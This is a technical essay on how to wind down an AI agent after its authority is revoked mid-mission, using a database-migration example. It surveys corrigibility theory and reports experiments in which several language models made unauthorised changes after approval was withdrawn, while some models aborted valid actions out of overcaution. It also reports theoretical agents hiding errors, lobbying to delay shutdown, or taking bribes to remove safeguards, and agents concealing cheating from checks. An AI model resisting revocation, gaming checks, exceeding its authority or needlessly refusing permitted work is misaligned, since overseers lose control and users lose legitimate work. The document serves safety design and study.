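Adding the same number to the score of every option an agent has after revocation affects whether the agent would prefer to be revoked, but not which option it then chooses.

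Suppose finishing the migration is worth 100 points to the agent, and there is a 50% chance that the company will revoke the mission. The agent could hide an error from the company, which reduces this chance to 10%. It could instead make an error on purpose, which raises the chance to 90%. Either trick costs ten points if the mission continues. The agent's expected points then depend on the value of the best way to wind down:

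| Value of winding down | Agent does neither | Agent hides an error | Agent makes an error on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 49 | **80.8** | 7.2 |
| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |
| 300 | 200 | 111 | **279** |

The value of −2 comes from the second score above. An agent with that score would clean up well after a revocation, but before one it would have a strong reason to hide its mistakes. In this example, the agent does better by hiding an error if winding down is worth less than 77.5, and by causing an error if winding down is worth more than 102.5. Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist for any two acts of this kind. They warn that an agent that values shutdown too highly might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press the button.

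Giving winding down the same value as finishing the mission solves the problem here, but a designer would have to know the right number before the mission starts. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, has the agent calculate it when someone presses the button, an idea he credits to Stuart Armstrong. The agent receives a single correction:

correction = (expected reward if nobody had pressed) − (expected reward after the press).

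With the numbers above, this would be 100 − (−2) = 102 points. The agent would then expect 100 points either way, so it would gain nothing from hiding or causing an error.

Holtman tested the correction on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car adds two points to the agent's score until the public presses a button to stop petrol car production, and subtracts two points afterwards. Each electric car always adds one point. The agent can also use part of its capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without the correction, it lobbied to delay the press whenever it had any power to do so. With the correction, it didn't lobby at any of the five levels of power he shows, and it switched to electric cars after the press.

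Holtman proves that the corrected agent, with a further adjustment, meets the five requirements of Soares and colleagues, but only in what he calls non-hostile universes. In one simulation, an outsider offered the agent extra petrol cars to remove the correction from its reward function. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied to delay the button press. When changing its reward function carried a penalty of 10,000 points, it took an offer of about 5,000 cars to persuade the agent. But such a large penalty would make the agent easy to threaten, because it would make concessions to avoid even a small risk of someone else changing the function.

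The correction also fails if the agent has a separate reason to press or disable the button, such as that doing so would let it build more cars. Holtman mentions that in later work he found a case where an agent meets all the formal requirements but is still less corrigible than people would want.

A more basic limitation for a revoked mission is that the correction doesn't depend on what the agent does after the press, so it can't improve a bad shutdown function. An agent with the tidy-database score would let the company revoke the mission without interference, and would then finish the copy. Roughly speaking, the correction also leads the agent to ignore how well the wind-down would go when it plans earlier steps, so it would have little reason to avoid scheduling a dangerous deletion that would cause difficulty after a revocation.

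### Requiring that shutdown be harmless

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, deal with this by making a requirement of the agent's conduct before the stop. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** it shuts down properly, along with any agents it has created, whenever a person asks.
- **Vigilance:** it makes sure that the person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, as far as the person can tell.
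- **Caution:** shutting it down does no harm on average.

Without the third condition, an agent could obey every order and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If stopping the agent would do serious damage, a sensible person wouldn't ask for it. The migration agent comes close to this at 14:00, when its lock and its scheduled deletion both make a hard stop harmful. A cautious agent would have scheduled the deletion only after somebody had checked the complete copy. It could also have locked a small group of records at a time, so that a stop at any moment would affect few customers.

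Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent, on average, benefits its user or at least does no harm. The user asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the agent obeys. The result is therefore never worse on average than shutting down, which is harmless under the caution condition.

The guarantee depends heavily on the person. If nobody at the company is watching the migration, nobody can ask for shutdown in time, and Carey and Everitt concede that constant supervision may be impractical. They also point out that their conditions allow some manipulation. For example, an agent might do a lot of good while persuading its user to give it more computing power.

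The caution condition also uses an average, so an agent can meet it despite a rare disaster. Suppose that in 99 missions out of 100, a hard stop leaves results worth ten points, and in the remaining one it causes a loss of 500. The average is 4.9 points, so the agent passes. Carey and Everitt assume that the points already reflect the user's dislike of risk, so a company that can't risk losing its database would have to score the loss as much more than 500 points. For a single mission, it is probably safer to require that, whenever the agent is stopped, people can repair any serious damage this leaves in the time available.

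An advantage of these conditions is that people can test them without knowing what the agent wants. The company could stop a trial migration at several points and record what breaks. This would show whether the agent can stop harmlessly, which matters most for residual actions because an agent that can do so doesn't need any.

### Putting safety values in a fixed order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate values and ranks them:

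1. Defer to people, by waiting for approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid effects that nobody can reverse.
5. Do the task.

Each value has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task can't make up for violating a safety value. The migration agent couldn't justify copying another batch without approval because the finished database would be useful. It also couldn't mislead the company to prevent an irreversible loss, because truthfulness ranks above reversibility. Any agent it creates must inherit the same values.

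In Nayebi's model, a switched-off agent enters a state it never leaves, so the ordering doesn't lead it to cancel a deletion after shutdown. The company would have to approve the cancellation before switching the agent off, or have someone else cancel the deletion. Nayebi also shows that an agent can be corrigible and still do harm overall. The proof rules this out with two conditions from Carey and Everitt, that the person overseeing the agent is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless.

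For a single decision, Nayebi proves that an agent with exactly these values waits for approval, tells the truth and keeps the switch working. A second result covers many steps and allows for small errors in what the agent has learned, but its conditions are very restrictive. Let *γ* be the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later, and *M* the most it can earn in one step. The proof requires several safety margins, each larger than 2*Mγ*/(1 − *γ*). One of these margins is smaller than the weight on reversibility, while *M* is more than four times that weight, because the three values ranked above reversibility each weigh more. The conditions can therefore hold only if *γ* is below 1/9.

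Such an agent would care so little about what happens next that it could hardly plan a migration. The theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure is also the agent's errors multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of steps. If *γ* is 1/10, the factor is over a billion after ten steps, and the bound is useless unless the errors are almost zero. The ranking may still be a sensible design for agents on long missions, but the theorem gives a company little assurance about those agents.

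Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break these rules. A program can check for violations over a limited number of steps. This kind of check suits a wind-down better than a whole mission, because a wind-down should have few steps and a fixed end.

### When a stop means different things

The models above have one button and one correct response to it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes the desired behaviour depend on the circumstances. In circumstances *C*, an agent should shut down on request and not try to prevent such requests, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad also drops the rule that an agent must never cause its own shutdown, because it may be good for an agent to encourage people to stop it before it does serious damage.

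This fits revocation better than a single rule does. An agent summarising reports can stop at once, while one flying a drone can't. But if the migration agent decides which circumstances apply, it can classify its half-finished copy as an emergency. The company should therefore define the circumstances using facts that other software can check, such as whether a lock is in place.

Thorstad mainly examines the claim that people couldn't shut down an AI system about to cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that the usual arguments for this claim need further assumptions and more evidence. Experiments have found that some AI models resist shutdown in some situations, although clearer instructions often reduce the resistance.

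One of his points is also useful for ordinary missions. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds on a walk, but also prefer to drop it when its owner tells it to. An agent can likewise generally prefer to finish a task, but prefer to stop when its authority is revoked. People also seldom stop a system without a reason, so an order to stop should make the agent take the possibility of harm more seriously.

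However, an agent that obeys only because it infers danger may be unreliable. If the company revokes the agent's authority over the migration because plans have changed, there may be no danger to infer, and the agent could conclude that the company has made a mistake. Carey and Everitt raise this problem with agents that learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Such agents may ignore an instruction if the person giving it makes errors or if the agents' initial assumptions are wrong. A revocation should count as a reason to stop even if the agent disagrees with it.

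Thorstad also warns that training an agent to accept shutdown can make it less useful. He discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent doesn't try to prolong its operation, but it also passes up gains that would take more time. In one example, the agent chooses the shorter run half the time, even though it could collect more coins in the longer one.

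The same indifference could lead an agent to skip a needed step in a wind-down. If stopping at once takes no time and cancelling the deletion takes a minute, the agent would have no preference between them and might leave the deletion in place. Giving every wind-down the same fixed length would avoid this, because the agent could then prefer to cancel the deletion and wait out the remaining time.

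### How five models responded to a loss of authority

Most of this theory describes idealised agents. Santos-Grueiro's tests of five real language models, mentioned earlier, covered 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first step, the service's owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on, such as a record's version.

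Each model had 288 runs. Half used an unprotected path, where the service applied any change the agent requested. The other half used a protected path, where the service checked the agent's authority at the moment of the change. In some runs the agent got no signal that anything had happened. In others it received a notice or had a tool to look up the current status.

This is how often the agents completed the task with an unauthorised change on the unprotected path:

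| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused many requests on security grounds, so its results come from a selected group of tasks.

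A notice helped much more than a status tool, mainly because most models seldom used the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after it changed in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12. A company should therefore notify the agent of the revocation rather than rely on it to check. Even a notice sent promptly can come too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had requested the change together with the preparation for it, before the notice could arrive.

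In 22 of the 36 cases in each column, the owner had withdrawn the agent's authority without offering a replacement, so the only correct act was to stop. When the agents had no signal, Qwen completed the task in 15 of these cases, GPT in 17, and Gemma and Sonnet in 21 each. Fable did so in all 11 cases for which its provider answered. When they had a notice, Fable and Sonnet made no unauthorised changes, and GPT made at most one where it should have stopped.

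The protected path prevented every unauthorised change, as it was designed to. This result doesn't show that the agents chose to stop, because a service that refuses a request looks the same afterwards whether the agent gave up or kept trying. In other cases the agents could regain authority, for example by reading the new version of a record and asking again. GPT succeeded in 30 of 42 such cases, and Qwen in nine.

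In 12 runs of Santos-Grueiro's experiment with bug-fixing agents, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to the live version of the software, and the service refused the agents' attempts. The agents then published to a separate test version in 11 runs and stopped in one. They were allowed to use the test version because the instructions named it as a fallback and the owner had approved it separately.

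The same persistence could be a problem after a revocation, because an agent looking for another permitted route may continue the revoked work under a different approval. For instance, the migration agent might have standing permission to make backups and could complete the copy by making a "backup" to the new server.

Agents can also stop too readily. In another study, a model received a record and a flag showing whether it was still valid, and had to go ahead or abort. Gemma and Sonnet never went ahead with an invalid record, and GPT did so in only four of 215 cases. But GPT aborted all 54 valid cases, while Gemma aborted 29 of them and Sonnet 32. Qwen made the opposite mistake and went ahead with 207 of 215 invalid records.

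The models in the study couldn't check the record again, and GPT gave this as its reason for aborting, so models may abort less often in normal work. Still, an agent that refuses everything after a revocation would leave the lock and the deletion in place. The experiments measured whether agents made or withheld a change, which is only part of what a wind-down requires. A test of whether a model can wind down properly would have to include both acts it should perform and acts it should refuse.

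### What training can add to a fence

A fence can block a request regardless of the agent's goals, and it works even if the agent never received the revocation notice. Training can't replace a fence in either respect, and it can't protect the company from an attacker who has copied the agent's credentials.

Training is most useful before revocation. A fence at the database doesn't make the agent keep its locks short or delay a deletion until the copy is complete. An agent trained to keep its work easy to stop might do both, much as an agent with an abortable plan prepares for the abort button to be pressed. The company would then face fewer hazards at 14:00.

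A preference for the smallest sufficient act can also help with acts the agent is still permitted to carry out. If the company lets the agent manage the old database's scheduled jobs for five minutes, the software may be unable to tell a necessary cancellation from a harmful one. An agent with this preference is less likely to make a harmful cancellation. The company should still make the permission as narrow as it can, since nobody has shown that current models reliably have this preference.

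Soares and colleagues argue that relying on barriers alone is a poor plan for more capable agents. They consider it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because the system may find a way around limits its builders thought were solid. For example, it could use an outside service that nobody registered, and its disposition may be the only thing that stops it. This is a reason to train agents to accept revocation, but it doesn't justify removing barriers from an agent that has done well in tests.

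Each method can also provide information about the other. If the migration agent sends 40 more copying requests after receiving the notice and the database refuses them, the company has learned that the agent's training did not keep it within the limits. The company should then take back the agent's five minutes of access to the scheduler and have the supervisor program cancel the deletion.

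## Writing the rules before the mission starts

If the company waits until 14:00 to decide who may touch the scheduler, it will decide in a hurry and with little information. A wind-down rule settles most of these questions before the agent takes its first lock. Software standards are only beginning to cover the subject. But the US government has for decades had to end contracts while contractors still held half-built parts and owed suppliers money, and its standard terms for doing so are a good model.

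### What a US federal contractor must do after a termination

*52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012) is a clause for federal contracts. It lets the government end all or part of the work whenever the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, decides that this is in the government's interest. The officer sends a notice stating how much of the work ends and when. The contractor then has these duties, unless the officer directs otherwise:

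| Duty | What the clause requires | Parallel in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | End the work named in the notice, place no new orders for it and end its subcontracts | Copy no more records, schedule no more jobs, stop the emails |
| Finish | Complete any work the notice did not end | The second agent goes on sending invoices |
| Protect | Preserve property it holds in which the government has an interest | Keep the old database and the 600,000 copies |
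| Deliver | Hand over, as directed, finished and unfinished parts, plans and information | Hand over the list of copied records |
| Settle | Deal with debts to subcontractors, with approval where the officer requires it | Settle the server rental |
| Keep records | Retain them for three years after the final settlement | Save the logs |

A wind-down rule should require urgent protective acts and merely allow optional ones, such as a note from the agent. Government contractors have a similar duty, and one that stops work and leaves the government's property out in the rain has broken the contract. If the rule only permitted a supervisor program to cancel a pending deletion, the program could do nothing and still comply.

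The duties start at once, even if the two sides haven't agreed on what the government owes. Likewise, customers shouldn't be locked out of their records during an argument about whether a revocation was fair.

The clause also gives the contractor a financial reason to do the job properly. The government pays the reasonable costs of storing property and settling with subcontractors, but deducts the value of any government property the contractor loses, apart from normal spoilage. An agent has no money at stake, which is another reason to keep its permissions narrow.

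The rules even cover a contractor that doesn't respond. The contractor has 120 days to list the leftover inventory and a year to propose a settlement. If it misses the second deadline, the officer may set the payment from whatever information is available. If it also failed to ask for an extension, it can't appeal.

The government has proposed shortening these periods. The March 2026 edition of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its purchasing rulebook, still includes the clause. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90-Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) describes a rule that would allow 60 days for the inventory and 90 for the settlement proposal. The government would update the clause to match, according to Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026). The proposed rule, published in June, gave no date for a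 final rule.

Contractors would have to supply the same information by the shorter deadline. Inside Government Contracts warns that some would therefore submit incomplete accounts or add estimates to protect themselves. An agent with five minutes to write a status note is in a similar position. It will know how many records it copied, but perhaps not how many emails went out, so the form should accept "unknown" as an answer.

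### A mission that is either active or over

The draft standard by McGuinness (July 2026) shows what revocation looks like in the software that issues an agent's tokens. An authorization server keeps a record of each approved mission, which is always in one of three states:

- **Active:** a person has approved the mission, and the server may issue tokens for it.
- **Revoked:** the user, the approver or an administrator has ended it, or a policy has.
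- **Expired:** the mission has reached its time limit.

Neither a revoked nor an expired mission can become active again. In both states the server must refuse every token request, whether for a new token, a renewal or a token for a sub-agent. An agent on a long mission must keep requesting tokens, so the server can cut off its supply without tracking down every service the agent uses. Optional companion standards may add states, but software must treat any state it doesn't recognise as inactive.

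After a mission is revoked, tokens that the server has issued keep working until they expire, because many services check only the token itself. The sample token in the draft lasts five minutes, so one issued at 13:59 would work until 14:04. A service can close this gap by checking the mission's state with the server at every request, but the draft makes that optional. There is no such gap when a mission reaches its time limit, because no token from the server may outlast that limit.

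In those four minutes, the agent could release its lock, but it could also copy another few thousand records, so the interval isn't a wind-down period. At 14:04 it would lose the ability to do either.

McGuinness notes that revocation doesn't undo completed actions, but gives no rule for unfinished ones. Since a revoked mission can never produce another token, any remaining actions seem to need a separate grant of authority. This is an inference from how the states work and does not appear in the draft.

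A mission in this system becomes active as soon as a person approves it, so if the company approves a wind-down grant for the agent in advance, the agent can use it before the revocation. It is safer to give the grant to the supervisor program, which has no part in the copying and can wait for the revocation. The draft's fields for resources, actions, spending limits and an end time can express most of such a grant. They can also limit the number of tokens, but this doesn't limit the number of acts, because one token may cover many requests.

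The related draft by Hardt adds a suspended state, but a suspended mission gets no tokens either, so the agent can't clean up while its mission is suspended. In Hardt's sketch of how companies might manage missions, an agent can also declare its own mission complete. If the migration agent did this at 13:59, the record would show a finished mission while the lock and the deletion were still in place. Completion should therefore trigger the same search for leftover locks and jobs as revocation does.

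### Clean, partial and unknown stops

Sato (2026), in *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems*, a draft on agents that delegate work to each other, comes closer to a wind-down rule. When someone revokes an agent's authority, the software that enforces the rules classifies the unfinished work:

| Classification | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The agent has reached a planned stopping point and has done nothing irreversible since | The software may finish the operation in progress, then stops the agent |
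| Partial | The agent has done something irreversible and its work is incomplete | The agent stops at once, and a person must review the case before any further action on what it affected |
| Unknown | The software can't tell | The same as partial |

Designers have to declare the stopping points in advance, and a task that has none can never end cleanly. The migration could have a stopping point after each batch of records, provided the agent releases its lock there.

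The migration as described would count as partial, because nobody can recall the emails. Read literally, the draft would then forbid anyone to cancel the deletion before a person had reviewed the case. Four hours is enough for a review, but if the deletion were due at 14:01, the company would lose its records while waiting. The draft would also stop the password change on ten servers halfway, although finishing it is safest. Assuming the worst is sensible when deciding what the agent may do, but the draft should exempt a few protective acts by someone else.

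Sato allows one exception. In the more serious cases, the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agents, may issue a "temporary suspension mandate" to preserve resources while a human principal decides what to do. This is the closest any of these drafts comes to a separate grant for residual actions, but it doesn't list the acts it covers. Cancelling the deletion should qualify because it would preserve the database, but releasing the lock might not qualify because it changes what people can do.

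Under the draft, the rules for resuming work also depend on why the agent's authority was revoked. After a compromise or a breach of the agent's limits, a human principal must approve any continuation. After a planned rotation or the operator's own decision to stop the agent, the operator can approve continuation alone but must notify the principal, by default within five minutes, and the principal may cancel the continuation. In every case, the new approval must cite the old one and can't be broader.

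### What lawmakers and developers have settled so far

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure that lets a system halt "in a safe state." It doesn't specify who should bring the system to that state or what actions they should take to do so. Like the Act's duties on logs, it won't apply before December 2027. OpenAI's rule for its own research runs, described earlier, does specify who should pause a suspicious run and how quickly, but not which cleanup actions may follow.

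*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a "graduated response". If ending all of an agent's authority would cause significant loss, the parties to a contract can instead narrow what it may do. Before the mission, they agree on what triggers a revocation, such as a breach of contract or an order from the person accountable for the agent, and on any periods for notice and for fixing a breach. The system then records when the agent's authority ended and when the agent stopped, so everyone can see how long it acted without authority.

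Any wind-down record should include those two times. A new grant suits a revoked mission better than narrowing the existing approval, because the fences would also block the acts that are still allowed. A period to fix problems makes sense between trading partners, but with a compromised agent it would give the attacker more time. The proposal allows for this difference because the trigger determines whether such a period applies.

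### A complete rule for the migration

The following rule is new, and nobody has tested it. It relies on a supervisor program with its own credentials.

The company writes the rule before the lock and the deletion job exist, so it can't name them. The rule refers instead to a mission register, where the database and the scheduler record every lock and job created under the migration's approval. The agent must not be able to write to this register, because it could then enter a security scan as one of its own jobs and have the supervisor cancel the scan.

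```
WIND-DOWN RULE: customer database migration
The head of IT approves this rule before the migration starts.
Only the head of IT may change it.

This rule takes effect at time T, when the ledger retires the migration approval. Every service the migration can reach also activates its fence at T.

REASON FOR REVOCATION
  The person who revokes chooses one: changed plans,
  wrong instructions, agent error, misconduct, compromise, unknown.
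  If nobody chooses: unknown.

The supervisor program must perform acts 1 to 4 with its own credentials. The agent may perform act 5 if the reason for revocation is changed plans or wrong instructions.

After its authority is revoked, the agent may still do five things. It may first save the details of every lock and job in the mission register, and the number of records in each database. It may then cancel every job in the register that would delete the old database, but it must do this first if a deletion is due within two minutes. It may release every lock in the register on the old database if the scheduler has confirmed the cancellations, the database passes its integrity check, and the security team has not asked to keep it unchanged. It may alert the people on the handover list, at the times the list gives, until one of them accepts. It may also add known facts to the status form.

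PROHIBITIONS                          WHO MAY LIFT THEM
  Copy records                        head of IT
  Delete the old database             head of IT
  Create jobs, agents or credentials  head of IT
  Delete copies on the new server     IT manager
  End or extend the rental            IT manager
  Email customers about the move      head of customer service

LIMITS
  Time:    act 5 ends at T + 5 minutes.
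           Acts 1 to 3 end at T + 90 minutes.
  Money:   no new spending. If the rental is still running
           24 hours after T, alert the IT manager.
  Number:  at most 10 attempts per job or lock.
           Exclude targets that enter the register after
           the last fence is up.

For evidence, the rules should require a log of every request, decision and result, kept where the agent cannot write. They should also require a check after act 3 that staff can update a record and that no scheduled job would delete the old database.

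An agent that needs new permission for a prohibited act must ask the person named above. For anything else, it must ask the database administrator, then her deputy, then the head of IT. Each request must name one act, one target and an end time. An unanswered request counts as refused.

DEFAULT
  Refuse everything else.
  If two lines conflict, apply the stricter one.
```

The default already refuses anything that isn't on the list, and the prohibitions control who can make exceptions. Without them, a tired deputy administrator could authorise the rest of the migration at 14:30.

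The agent may do very little here, less than the company could safely allow if it had only changed its plans. But the supervisor program can do the urgent acts in seconds whatever the reason for the revocation, so the company can protect its data before it establishes the reason. A company without such a program could let the agent do acts 2 and 3 after a simple change of plans, under a separate grant limited to the targets of those acts.

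### Three requests after 14:00

| | Cancel the deletion | Release the lock | Copy 400,000 records as a "backup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks, and when | Supervisor program, 14:01 | Supervisor program, 14:02 | Agent, 14:06 |
| Is the act on the list? | Yes, act 2 | Yes, act 3 | No, and the rule prohibits it |
| Do its conditions hold? | It has none | No, the scheduler hasn't confirmed the cancellation | Not applicable |
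| Decision | Allow | Refuse for now | Refuse, and pass the request to the head of IT |

The first request is straightforward because the register shows that the 18:00 job belongs to the migration and would delete the old database, and the supervisor has already saved the job's details.

At 14:02 the scheduler has not replied, so the lock must stay in place. The supervisor sends the cancellation again. The scheduler confirms at 14:03, the database passes its check, and a new request to release the lock succeeds at 14:04. If the scheduler never replied, the supervisor would stop after ten attempts. Customers would still be unable to update their records, but an administrator would have until 18:00 to remove the job by hand. The rule allows a longer lockout to avoid losing customers' changes.

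The agent justifies its third request by reporting that the disk holding the old database is showing errors, and proposes to save the remaining records on the new server. The warning may be true, so the head of IT refuses the request but asks the database administrator to examine the disk. If it is failing, the administrator can make an ordinary backup under her own authority, which protects all 1,000,000 records without continuing the migration. If only the new server had enough space, the head of IT could permit one named copy there until a fixed time. The agent also has little to gain from exaggerating, because even a true warning normally leads to somebody else making the backup.

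### Fixed lists and general standards

A rule like this produces the same result however persuasive the request is, and simple software can apply it. Its weakness is that it may not work in situations its writers didn't foresee.

Suppose the hosting company processes the agent's 13:59 request, confirming at 14:40 that it has extended the rental by a month and allowing free cancellation until 15:00. The supervisor program could cancel immediately, but the rule prohibits it from changing the rental. Nobody on the handover list is answering, so the company pays for a month it doesn't want. A general standard, such as "prevent avoidable loss to the company", would have allowed the cancellation. But the agent could also have cited that standard to justify finishing the copy, since abandoning it would waste the money already spent.

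The federal clause combines both approaches. Most of its duties are specific, but the contractor must also take "any action that may be necessary" to protect the government's property. The government can accept this open wording because it can inspect the contractor's records for three years afterwards, refuse to pay unreasonable costs and deduct the value of lost property. None of these sanctions directly affects an agent, and a later check can't restore a deleted database.

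*Law at the Speed of AI* also points out that an agent running an online shop could obey fixed clauses, such as a spending limit and a list of approved trading partners, while misleading customers about prices. It proposes pairing such clauses with a standard in ordinary language, which a separate program applies to each act. If an act satisfies the clauses but seems to breach the standard, a person decides whether it goes ahead.

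This pairing suits a wind-down as long as the standard can only hold back acts on the list, never permit others. Suppose an administrator has begun repairing the old database while the migration's lock keeps everyone else out. All three conditions for releasing the lock might hold, but letting customers in during the repair could damage their records. A standard such as "do not expose customer data to damage" might apply here, and the program would then ask a person before releasing the lock.

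But the program that applies the standard can be too cautious, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when it refused every valid action in a study described earlier. If such a program held back the cancellation and nobody answered before 18:00, the company would lose the data that the standard was meant to protect. Act 2 should therefore be exempt, since a mistaken cancellation does little harm.

General standards are more useful to the person who decides on new permissions, because she can investigate and ask questions. The five tests for winding down could guide her without letting the agent apply them to itself.

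The company can also make the list more complete by going through the agent's permissions one at a time. For each thing the agent can create, such as a lock, a job, an order or another agent, someone asks what would remain if the agent stopped immediately afterwards. This would reveal a rental that renews itself, for example. If the answers fill 20 pages, it is probably better to give the agent a smaller mission.

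### Rehearsing the revocation

A company can try out its rule by running the mission on a test copy with invented customer records, and revoking the agent's authority at a random moment. Neither the agent nor the staff on the handover list should know when this will happen. After each run, the company would record:

- how long staff and customers were unable to update records;
- whether any record was lost or changed without authority;
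- what the agent attempted after the revocation, and what the fences refused;
- which refused requests a reviewer thinks the rule should have allowed;
- how long it took for somebody to accept the handover.

Each run should have a comparison run in which the company stops the agent at the same point and permits no further action. If this hard stop causes no harm that the residual action would have prevented, the rule may not need to allow that action.

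Stopping the agent at random times keeps testers from choosing only convenient moments, but the stops mostly fall in the long, uneventful stretches of a mission. Suppose the migration takes three hours and is dangerous to interrupt for only two seconds, after the scheduler accepts the deletion job and before the register shows it. A random stop has a 2 in 10,800 chance of falling in that interval. In 100 rehearsals, the chance of hitting it at least once is about 1.8%, and raising this to 95% would take about 16,000 rehearsals. The company should therefore add planned stops just before and just after the agent takes a lock, schedules a job or gives work to another agent.

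The rehearsals should also include faults. A company could cut the link between a receiver and its gateways, as Liu and colleagues did. It could also suppress the scheduler's reply, switch off the supervisor program, or enter a job in the register twice. One rehearsal should take place on a Saturday night to check that somebody on the handover list answers the phone.

If 100 independent rehearsals produce no failure, the true failure rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is too high for a mission that could destroy the only copy of a company's records, so the company would need a backup the agent can't reach.

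The figure also doesn't account for conditions that the rehearsals left out. A simulated mail service will put up its fence because the testers built it to, but the real provider may not offer one. If the agent has access to a service that nobody listed, the test copy will probably lack that service too. Random stops also don't imitate an attacker who has read the rule and can choose the moment and the fault that suit him best.

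An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a rehearsal. The agents in the Hugging Face incident hid signs of cheating because they expected a check. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in real use. Tests give stronger evidence about the fences and the supervisor program, which should work however the agent behaves. Even those results go out of date when the model, the tools or the provider changes, so the company should repeat the planned stops after each change.
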